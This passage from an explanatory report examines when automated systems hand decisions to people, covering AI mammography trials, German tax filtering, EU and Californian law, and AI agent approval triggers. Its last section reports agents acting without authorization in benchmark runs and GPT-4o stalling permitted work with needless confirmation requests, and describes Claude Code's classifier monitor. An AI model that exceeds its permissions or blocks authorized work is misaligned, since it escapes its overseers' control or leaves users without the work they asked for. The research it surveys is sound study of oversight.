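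Some researchers choose the score by how much reading it would save. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a 2023 simulation in which the team chose in advance a score that would clear about half of all examinations without a human reader. A cut-off like this guarantees that time is saved, but the team then has to check separately how many cancers are in the examinations that score below it.

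### The Swedish trial

The largest body of evidence from a randomized trial comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or reading with AI support. The hospital's image archive assigned each woman automatically after the radiographer took the images. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and the results for the first 80,000 women.

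In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every examination, and a score of 10 triggered a reading by a second radiologist. If the program failed to produce a score, as it did for 306 of the first 40,000 women in the group, the examination went to ordinary reading.

The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after looking at the images without the marks. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, every radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

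*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for the full sample. The last two rows of the table come from the 2026 follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
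| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a normal result | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group and found 29 per cent more cancers per thousand women. They recalled almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer, at 772 and 765.

*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening round. The trial used their rate as its main measure because they include the cancers that screening missed. Before the trial began, its designers decided to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in this rate. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report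 that the rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The upper limit of 18 per cent was narrowly within the margin.

A statement from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for better sensitivity is stronger. Some of that improvement might come from *overdiagnosis*, finding cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. However, Gommers and colleagues found the gain in sensitivity among invasive cancers, the more dangerous kind.

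The trial tested the cut-off together with the marks and the visible scores, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, double reading found 0.44 more cancers per thousand women than single reading, so reducing the number of readers would not by itself be expected to find more cancers. The marks and scores probably more than made up for the missing second reader. A hospital that copied the cut-off but hid the scores from its radiologists could not count on the same results.

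All the readings also took place at one unit, with one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that if AI support proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much.

### Leaving low-scoring images unread

In the first part of the trial, the cancers were heavily concentrated at the top of the scale.

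| Score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, outside the top 1% of risk | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| Top 1% of risk | 490 | 136 | 278 |

With the invented costs from earlier, a machine could clear everyone who scored 1 to 7, even if a reading cost only 0.05, because their risk of cancer was about 0.02 per cent. Women in the top group had a 28 per cent risk, below the 50 per cent needed for a machine to recall them without a reader if readers never make mistakes. These risks are all slightly too low because they leave out cancers that the radiologists missed.

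Radiologists read about 5,000 low-scoring examinations for each cancer they found among them, which would take 100 hours at the speed Lång and colleagues assume, 50 an hour. If nobody had read these examinations, the remaining workload would have fallen by another two-thirds, and up to six of the 244 cancers would have gone undetected at screening.

Several research groups have studied this next step, in which the machine may decide only the low-risk cases and people read everything else. This is a reversed list, like the one for Britain's passport gates. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, compared this approach with ordinary double reading on the same 31,301 women. Under the AI approach, nobody read the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Because every examination also went through ordinary double reading, the researchers could identify cancers in the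 examinations that the machine had rated low-risk.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports the trial's results. The company makes Transpara, the program used in the trial, so it has an interest in favourable results. Readings fell by 63.6 per cent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per thousand women, while recalls rose from 48 to 55 per thousand. That is about six additional false alarms for each additional cancer detected, which is worthwhile if a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

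ScreenPoint Medical counted 11 cancers missed by the AI approach and 54 missed by ordinary reading. In about ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two ordinary readers had noticed the cancer, so it may have been hard to see. A comparison at the time of screening can't count cancers that both approaches missed, because doctors diagnose those only later. It is therefore weaker evidence of safety than MASAI's two-year follow-up.

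A Dutch study from 2025 added a second condition. Its software estimated both the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. Only when the estimate was certain did the software decide alone, clearing women with a low probability and recalling those with a high one. Two radiologists read all other exams.

Sarah Verboom's team tested this on 41,469 past examinations, which included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Healthcare in Europe reports 6.6 cancers and 23.7 recalls per thousand examinations, similar to ordinary double reading. Radiologists would still have read about 62 per cent of the examinations, so less time was saved than in Córdoba. The images dated from 2003 to 2018, so the result did not affect any woman's care.

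The Dutch researchers, quoted in AJMC, also suggested a more cautious version. The machine would decide alone only when the estimated probability of cancer was low and the estimate was certain, and radiologists would make every decision to recall. The machine could still miss a cancer, but it could not recall a healthy woman on its own.

An image score also leaves out any symptoms the woman has noticed. Radiologists recalled 440 of the MASAI women who scored 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. A programme that leaves low-scoring images unread therefore needs a separate trigger that sends any woman with a symptom to a person, whatever her score.

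Machine-only reading is still experimental. ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers it. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Verboom described it as a future possibility and added, "We're not there yet". A British trial of 700,000 women is testing a smaller change, in which software replaces the second reader but one person still reads every image (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

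### A threshold that failed on newer images

Kelly and colleagues found that switching to a different scanner model can change how a threshold performs, even when the manufacturer is the same. Google's software recalled 6.3 per cent of women imaged on the older model and 10.9 per cent of those imaged on the newer one.

The team then ran the software alongside normal screening at 12 sites in London from November 2023 to February 2024, without letting it affect the women's care. They had set the thresholds using images from around 2016, and after about two weeks it was clear that the software was flagging far too many women for recall.

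| | Software, first threshold | Human first reader | Software, new threshold | Human first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screening service | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Second screening service | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the human reader's. With the new threshold, the gap was within that limit at the first service but still more than five points at the second.

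The software could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. In both the old and the new images, it gave a randomly chosen breast with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen breast without it about 98 per cent of the time. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more women's scores exceed the threshold. Chow's rule therefore requires each score to correspond to the right probability, as well as good ranking.

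New scanners were part of the explanation, but human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the share of women with cancer changed during the study.

This error was easy to notice because it produced too many recalls. If a scanner lowered the scores instead, the software would recall fewer women. If only the software read the mammograms, this could look like a gain in efficiency until the interval cancers appeared a year or more later.

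The software's ranking may also be more or less accurate in other settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies from 2015 to 2025 and finds that the average chance of ranking a cancer above a normal case is about 89 per cent, but the plausible range for a new setting is 73 to 96 per cent. The review concludes that a programme can't rely on the average without testing the software on its own patients.

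### Checks on the images and the threshold

One kind of check stops the software from scoring images outside its remit. Google's software excludes images below a minimum size, examinations with missing or additional views, and women with breast implants. Two human readers still assess these cases, which made up about 7 per cent of the women in Kelly and colleagues' estimate of the workload, so the check adds fairly little reading work.

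The software also excludes images too poor to read, but it relies on the first human reader to identify them. If nobody reads the low-scoring images, a blurred image or one that leaves out part of the breast will go unnoticed. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the AITIC researchers call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring before any programme adopts machine-only reading.

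Checks like these would not have caught the problem in London, because images from the newer scanner can have the right size and the right views. A programme could list the scanner models it has tested the software on and send images from any other model to radiologists. This would catch a new scanner model but not a gradual change in the population or in how staff take the images.

Uncertainty estimates, like the one in the Dutch study, might catch more. AJMC reports that the software distinguished cancers from normal cases better when it was certain than when it was uncertain. But the images came from a single country's screening programme, so the result does not show that the software would become less certain on an unfamiliar scanner, where it could be wrong and still certain.

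Software updates can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program on Norwegian examinations. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. The share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45 per cent. The update was an improvement, but a hospital that kept its old cut-off would be using a trigger it had not tested.

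The unread images are difficult to monitor directly because they contain so few cancers. If radiologists checked a random tenth of the 30,464 low-scoring MASAI examinations, they would find 0.6 cancers on average. If a fault tripled the number of cancers in the group, they would find about two, too few to distinguish a fault from chance.

The share of women whom the software clears can reveal a problem before any cancers come to light. About 76 per cent of the MASAI women scored 1 to 7, so a rise to 85 per cent after a clinic installed a new scanner would be a reason to investigate. A change in the mix of women could also cause such a rise, and Kelly and colleagues saw large variations from week to week.

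A programme could also treat a new scanner or a software update as a trigger, and have people read every image until it has retested the threshold. The London team took about two weeks to notice that its recall threshold was wrong. Testing a threshold for clearing women would take much longer, because the programme would have to wait for interval cancers. During that time, radiologists would still have to do the work that the software was supposed to save them.

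## Laws that say when a person must decide: German tax and EU rules on AI

A screening programme largely chooses which mammograms a radiologist must read, but for some other decisions, legislators have written the trigger. German tax law lets a computer decide unless there is a reason to involve an official, whereas EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Under both laws, someone has to determine whether a person who approves whatever the computer proposes has made a decision.

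### A tax return that no official reads

Germany rewrote its tax code in 2016 so that computers could handle more returns from start to finish. Berlin's finance department, the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, explains in *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025) that staff were becoming scarcer. Section 155(4), reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, lets a tax office issue, correct or cancel an assessment entirely by machine as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

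"Reason" is an open-ended trigger, and the section gives only one example, a taxpayer filling in a designated field on the return. Section 150(7) entitles taxpayers to such a field on any return that a machine might assess. They can use it for anything they think an official should look at.

Most of the other reasons come from section 88(5), which allows tax offices to use a *risk management system*, software that selects the returns to check. The section sets four minimum conditions. The system must randomly select a sufficient number of returns for an official to check in full. Officials must check whatever the system flags, and they must be able to select cases themselves. The authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its purpose.

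Suppose a nurse in Augsburg files her tax return electronically. A filter compares her figures with her previous year's return and with data the tax office already holds, such as the wages her employer reported. If no rule flags her return and nobody has another reason to look at it, the computer issues her assessment without an official seeing what she declared. Any of the changes below would send her return to an official.

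| What changes | What starts the handover | What the official has to check |
|---|---|---|
| She claims a kind of expense she has never claimed before | A rule in the filter | The points the filter flags |
| The system draws her return in its random selection | Chance | The whole return |
| Last year an official stored a note that her rental income needs checking | The official's note | The matter in the note |
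| She explains in the free-text field why a training course should be deductible | Her own entry | Her explanation |

The free-text field is a trigger the nurse can set off herself, without having to prove that the machine would get her case wrong. But someone hiding income will leave it blank, so the field protects taxpayers from mistakes much better than it protects the state from evasion.

The filter checks for known signs of risk, so it leaves unanticipated kinds of error with the machine, unlike the reversed list at Britain's passport gates. The random selection can still catch such errors because it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen them.

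### How well the German selection works

In Bavaria, the filter produced no queries for 37.3 per cent of the 5.3 million income tax returns processed in 2020, according to the state audit office's annual report (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, *Jahresbericht 2022*, 2022). A computer generally assessed those returns alone. The share without queries was 51 per cent in the departments that mainly handle employees and pensioners, but 16.6 per cent in those that handle businesses, the self-employed and landlords. In Baden-Württemberg, computers handled 18 per cent of cases without an official in 2025, according to a government reply published by the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg.

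Outsiders can't examine the rules because Section 88(5) forbids the authorities to publish details that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. For example, if taxpayers knew that the filter ignored claims below €500, they could claim €499. Public audit offices are therefore the best source on whether the triggers work.

An audit in Baden-Württemberg came close to a natural experiment, because the filter could check at most seven rental properties per taxpayer and officials had to handle landlords with more properties without its help. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) found clearly more errors in those cases and concluded that the system basically works. The comparison probably overstates the filter's benefit, because landlords with more properties also have more complicated returns.

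The random selection has done worse. From the 2018 tax year, Rhineland-Palatinate cut the share of returns it selects at random from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, the figure in the other states. With 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, that means about 26,000 full checks instead of 39,000. The state's audit office examined 488 assessments from the random selection and found fault with 60 per cent (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020).

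Not all of these assessments had the wrong amount of tax, because the auditors also counted cases in which officials had not clarified the facts. The errors left a net €175,000 in tax uncollected, or about €360 for each assessment examined. Officials had made further inquiries in only one case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they often hadn't checked simple facts such as the distance from home to work. The auditors saw no difference between these supposedly full checks and the ordinary ones, in which officials look only at what the filter has flagged.

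In Bavaria, the tax administration's own inspectors criticized the handling of 34 per cent of 349 randomly selected cases.

Poor checking of the random cases does more harm than losing tax, because the authorities also use these cases to measure missed triggers. Suppose the filter raises no query on 400,000 returns, and 5 per cent of them, or 20,000, contain an error worth correcting. A random 2 per cent sample would contain 8,000 returns, about 400 of them with such an error. If officials notice only 160, the authorities will estimate an error rate of 2 per cent, or 8,000 faulty returns among the 400,000, and may decide that the filter can safely let more through.

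Officials' own judgement is uneven too. They sort taxpayers into three risk classes, and the filter applies looser limits to the lowest-risk class. The criteria are mostly abstract, and Bavarian employee-tax units placed anywhere from none to 62.5 per cent of taxpayers in the lowest class. The auditors also found that officials had put only three of 88 people whose tax fraud investigations ended in 2019 in the highest class, and five in the lowest.

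Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) called for the obvious remedy, tighter criteria. The state's tax administration replied that strict definitions would defeat the purpose, which was to use what officials know about a particular taxpayer. That argument depends on officials updating their ratings as they learn more, but when they had to review a rating, they changed it in only 5.4 per cent of 1,906 cases. The administration said this was because taxpayers are usually either trustworthy or not, and seldom change.

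### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is triggered when an organization bases a decision "solely" on automated processing and the decision has a legal effect on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A tax assessment has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example. A film recommendation would normally have neither effect.

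If both parts hold, the organization may let the computer decide only under one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The handover then happens after the machine has decided, and only if the person asks. German tax assessments fit the exception for decisions authorized by law. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

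Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender could try to evade it by having software refuse applicants and an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, then arguing that a person had decided. In guidance they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that organizations could not avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

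Courts have also examined whether human review was meaningful. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was not much more than a symbolic act.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In the SCHUFA case, a person made the final decision, but at a different company from the one that ran the software. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

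If this argument had succeeded, the applicant would have had nobody to turn to, because the bank that took the decision didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as taking a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which had to interpret Article 22 for a German court, called this a gap in legal protection. On 7 December 2023 it ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

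The judgment makes it much harder to avoid the trigger by adding a person at the end of the process, but it replaces a fairly definite word with a vague one. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank. If its staff refuse 990 of them, the bank clearly draws strongly on the score. If they examine everyone's income and refuse 600, the answer is less clear, and the Court gave no percentage or test to settle it.

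The credit agency also can't always tell whether it has made a "decision", because that depends on how its customers use the score. The same score may be decisive at one bank and a minor factor at another. An agency can deal with this in its contracts, for example by forbidding banks to refuse anyone on the score alone, but it would have to check that they comply. This is a drawback of the ruling, though the alternative would have left applicants without an explanation from anybody.

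The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal, because an exception may still apply. The German court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring met the conditions for an exception, and the Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

### Changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed. The exceptions would stay much the same, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, an applicant can argue that automation was not "necessary" because the bank has loan officers. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the problem of the nominal reviewer would remain. The proposal was in a separate bill from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026.

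Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but changed its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A nominal human review therefore does not take a decision outside the rules. But the Act also allows many more automated decisions than before, as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

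### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to *high-risk* systems, including software for credit scoring, recruitment and dismissal. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
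- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 mostly lets the overseer decide when to use these abilities. It has no general rule that a person must review each decision, or that the system must hand over when its output is uncertain. The oversight measures only have to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

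The emergency clause for nuclear reactors also lets the person on duty judge when to use it. But reactor operators rarely use it and must report it at once when they do. The overseer of a credit system might see hundreds of correct results before a wrong one, and nobody may notice if they let the wrong one through.

Article 14 is much more specific about *remote biometric identification*, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The checks must be separate for the same reason that reactor channels must be independent. If, for illustration, each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two independent reviewers will both confirm only one in a hundred. But if the second always agrees with the first, the pair will be wrong as often as one person alone.

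This check is easy to audit, since a log can record who confirmed a match and when. It doesn't cover passport gates, which only verify that a traveller is the person in the passport. EU or national law may also waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum work where legislators consider it disproportionate, and these authorities are among the most likely users of the technology.

### Dates, guidance and standards

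Article 14 was due to apply in August 2026 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, but an amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, the amendment moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

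A main reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the detailed documents they needed. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk. European standards bodies had planned to finish their technical standards in 2025, but were still drafting the one on human oversight when the Commission proposed the postponement that November. A company that follows an officially recognized standard can presume that it complies with the law. The standard will therefore set out the details of Article 14's open-ended duty before anyone has to apply it, as manufacturers' declarations do for automated cars.

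The German tax filter probably falls outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only applies rules written by people. The reply from Baden-Württemberg states explicitly that the risk management system, not an AI application, selects the cases for automatic handling. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, covers a simple rule as much as a neural network.

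### California's ban on dismissal by software alone

California's legislature chose a much shorter list in Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. The bill bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline a worker, and requires them to tell workers when they have used one. It passed the Assembly 53–14 and the Senate 28–10 and went to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026).

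An employer can easily tell whether it is dismissing someone, but under Article 22 it may have to judge whether a worse shift pattern affects a driver as significantly as a legal decision would. The drawback of this certainty is that the bill doesn't cover hiring or promotion, or an algorithm that gives someone fewer hours, unless that counts as discipline.

The sponsors' broader 2025 bill also covered hiring and promotion, according to HR Dive. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) also reported that he found the rules overly broad. The 2026 bill avoids much of that objection by leaving out hiring and promotion.

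The Californian ban also uses the word "solely", but the bill has a second trigger that covers employers who add a nominal reviewer. When an automated system was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). The senator's press release describes this duty more broadly, as covering any dismissal or disciplinary decision that a system assists. "Corroborate" suggests finding support for the decision beyond the system's output, which a manager who only clicks "approve" has not done.

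Workers could ask to review the data behind a decision, which would help them show that nobody had checked it. But they couldn't sue under the bill themselves. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors would enforce it, and they would have to find out what a manager did in the few minutes before approving a dismissal.

### Whether a required review changes anything

The evidence is mixed, and it suggests that the reviewer's information and time matter more than the legal requirement for a review. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they received. Staff could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Experiments on habitual approval, described in the next section, also give reason to doubt reviewers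 who mostly see correct results.

A low rate of changes does not prove that reviewers are careless, since the software may usually be right. Their behaviour when the software is wrong is more informative. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form an opinion without the score.

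This counts against treating every required review as a formality. It also shows that a law would have to secure enough time for reviewers to examine each case, because a manager with 100 proposed dismissals to approve in an hour has 36 seconds for each and no time to open a file. That manager would satisfy a bare ban on "solely" automated decisions, at least on paper, but not a requirement of "meaningful" involvement. Under the second rule, though, an employer can't be sure in advance how much more review would be enough.

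Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by listing what the reviewer must do, as well as the cases that need a review. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz proposed such a list for the random tax checks, which the law requires to be "comprehensive" without defining the term. Officials would have to examine the whole return, however small the amounts, request the necessary documents instead of accepting a claim because it seemed plausible, and record their reasoning so that others could follow it. The tax administration agreed only to review its instructions.

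The auditors also wanted a second person to look at the random cases. Some offices in North Rhine-Westphalia already have special teams for this, and a working group of the German tax authorities reported that the teams' careful checks had given useful hints for improving the filter. Bavaria considered copying them but decided against it in 2022, arguing that no evidence from across the states showed that such teams improved the work. In their follow-up, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, 2025), the Bavarian auditors point out that only North Rhine-Westphalia has such teams, so other states could hardly have any evidence. Bavaria has relied on training instead, although the auditors found in 2022 that earlier attempts to raise officials' awareness had failed.

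## AI agents that stop for approval or pass a request to another model

A programmer may approve a hundred commands from an AI agent in an afternoon, much as a manager may approve a hundred dismissals in an hour. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) defines an agent as a language model placed within a control loop, an interface, a record of the current state and a set of permissions. The loop lets the model choose an action, see the result and choose again. The permissions determine which actions need a person, so they contain the trigger for a handover.

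The law may require a person to oversee an agent, but the agent's developers still have to decide when it stops to ask that person for approval. It can ask before every action, when it judges itself unsure, or when a listed condition is met.

### Every action, doubtful actions or listed actions

In its manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for approval before running any command or changing any file. It can't do anything risky without that approval, so it almost never fails to stop when it should. The protection then depends entirely on whether the user reads the request.

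An agent that asks only when it is unsure interrupts people much less. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a weaker model that hands over to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating an estimate of its own chance of success, and hands over when the expected benefit outweighs the cost. In simulations, the method worked only when these estimates were accurate. The paper does not establish whether the signals from current language models are accurate enough.

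When the conditions for stopping are listed, software outside the model can enforce them. If deleting a database is on the list, the agent has to ask for approval even when it is certain that the user wants the database deleted.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, would use fixed checks in stable conditions, but in uncertain conditions it would have people step in as problems arise. It also puts stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to someone outside the organization.

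### Proposed triggers and their tests

*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes three triggers for an agent to contact a person: its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold, the step is irreversible and marked as needing approval, or the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its allotted steps.

The demonstration is a single simulated repair. An agent finds two configuration files for a failing service and cannot tell which one is in use. Its confidence falls below 0.8, so it asks an engineer, who picks the file with one click. The agent asks him again before restarting the service, because restarts are on the approval list. The example shows how the messages work, but it doesn't measure how often the triggers would fire unnecessarily or fail to fire when needed, and the agent never runs out of steps.

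*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) bases its triggers on what an action needs before it can go ahead. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", the request doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why. The payroll tool requires those details, so the agent should ask for exactly those. If the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, such as whether an earlier step worked, it should make one limited check and hand over if that fails. If the action creates a commitment, the agent should state what it is about to do and get approval for that specific action.

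They tested these triggers on seven models in 144 simulated tasks involving personnel records and computer servers. The agent was supposed to stop in 120 of the tasks, because something necessary was missing, and go ahead in the other 24, where the user had supplied everything. Each model worked without a safety policy, then with the policy in its instructions, and then with separate software checking every action before it ran. The table gives the share of hazardous tasks blocked and the number of authorized tasks completed for four of the models.

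| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 19 of 24 | 83%, 1 of 24 | 90%, 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68%, 17 of 24 | 78%, 19 of 24 | 90%, 20 of 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 22 of 24 | 63%, 20 of 24 | 88%, 18 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 7 of 24 | 76%, 2 of 24 | 90%, 19 of 24 |

With the policy in its instructions, GPT-4o almost stopped working because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The outside check avoided this and blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of the hazardous tasks for all seven models. But Llama completed fewer authorized tasks with the check than without it.

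A program can easily test whether a required field is empty, but deciding whether the user has approved a particular action takes judgement. The outside check uses a second model to decide this, and that model reads the conversation but not the agent's reasoning. One item on the list is therefore open-ended. The evidence is also preliminary, since the result of a single authorized task changes the completion rate by four percentage points.

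### Whether agents ask when they should

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the missing details. The researchers checked that agents could rarely pass by guessing.

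The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when given all the details and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Database tasks, all details | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, all details | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
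| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The models could do most of the work but often did not notice what information was missing. On the database tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about 61 per cent of the gaps. A task needs every gap filled, so even a fairly good rate of asking leads to many failures. An agent that independently notices each of four gaps 60 per cent of the time will notice all four in 13 per cent of attempts.

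These models are from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask relevant questions, and it improved even on the kind of task it had not trained on. Poor judgement about when to ask is therefore at least partly a matter of training.

An agent may also need to ask because it lacks permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about permission. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can reasonably interpret this as permission to move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but it may need approval to delete the thumbnail permanently.

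The models first judged a proposed action and then, in 48 of the scenarios, did the task themselves with simulated tools. Every model chose to ask less often when doing the task than when judging the action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't determine how often an agent will ask from what it says it would do in a described situation.

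Three of the models also worked from explicit written rules, with 97.3 to 100 per cent accuracy. All six of their errors on the main set were unnecessary questions. These results support listing triggers, although they seem to conflict with GPT-4o's collapse in the test by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. But the models here were newer, and the correct decision followed directly from the rule, whereas GPT-4o had to judge whether the user's earlier approval was enough.

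The right answer is also hard to determine when no rule settles it. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios and agreed unanimously on only 79. The models treated actions nobody had requested as off limits, but the students often thought the agent should simply go ahead.

Pochampally also describes *AuthorizationBench*, which turns 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. Agents acted without authorization in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first.

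### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic had a practical reason to move away from asking users before every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

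In auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, and the user can review and reverse them later. A separate model, called a *classifier*, reviews every other action and either allows or blocks it.

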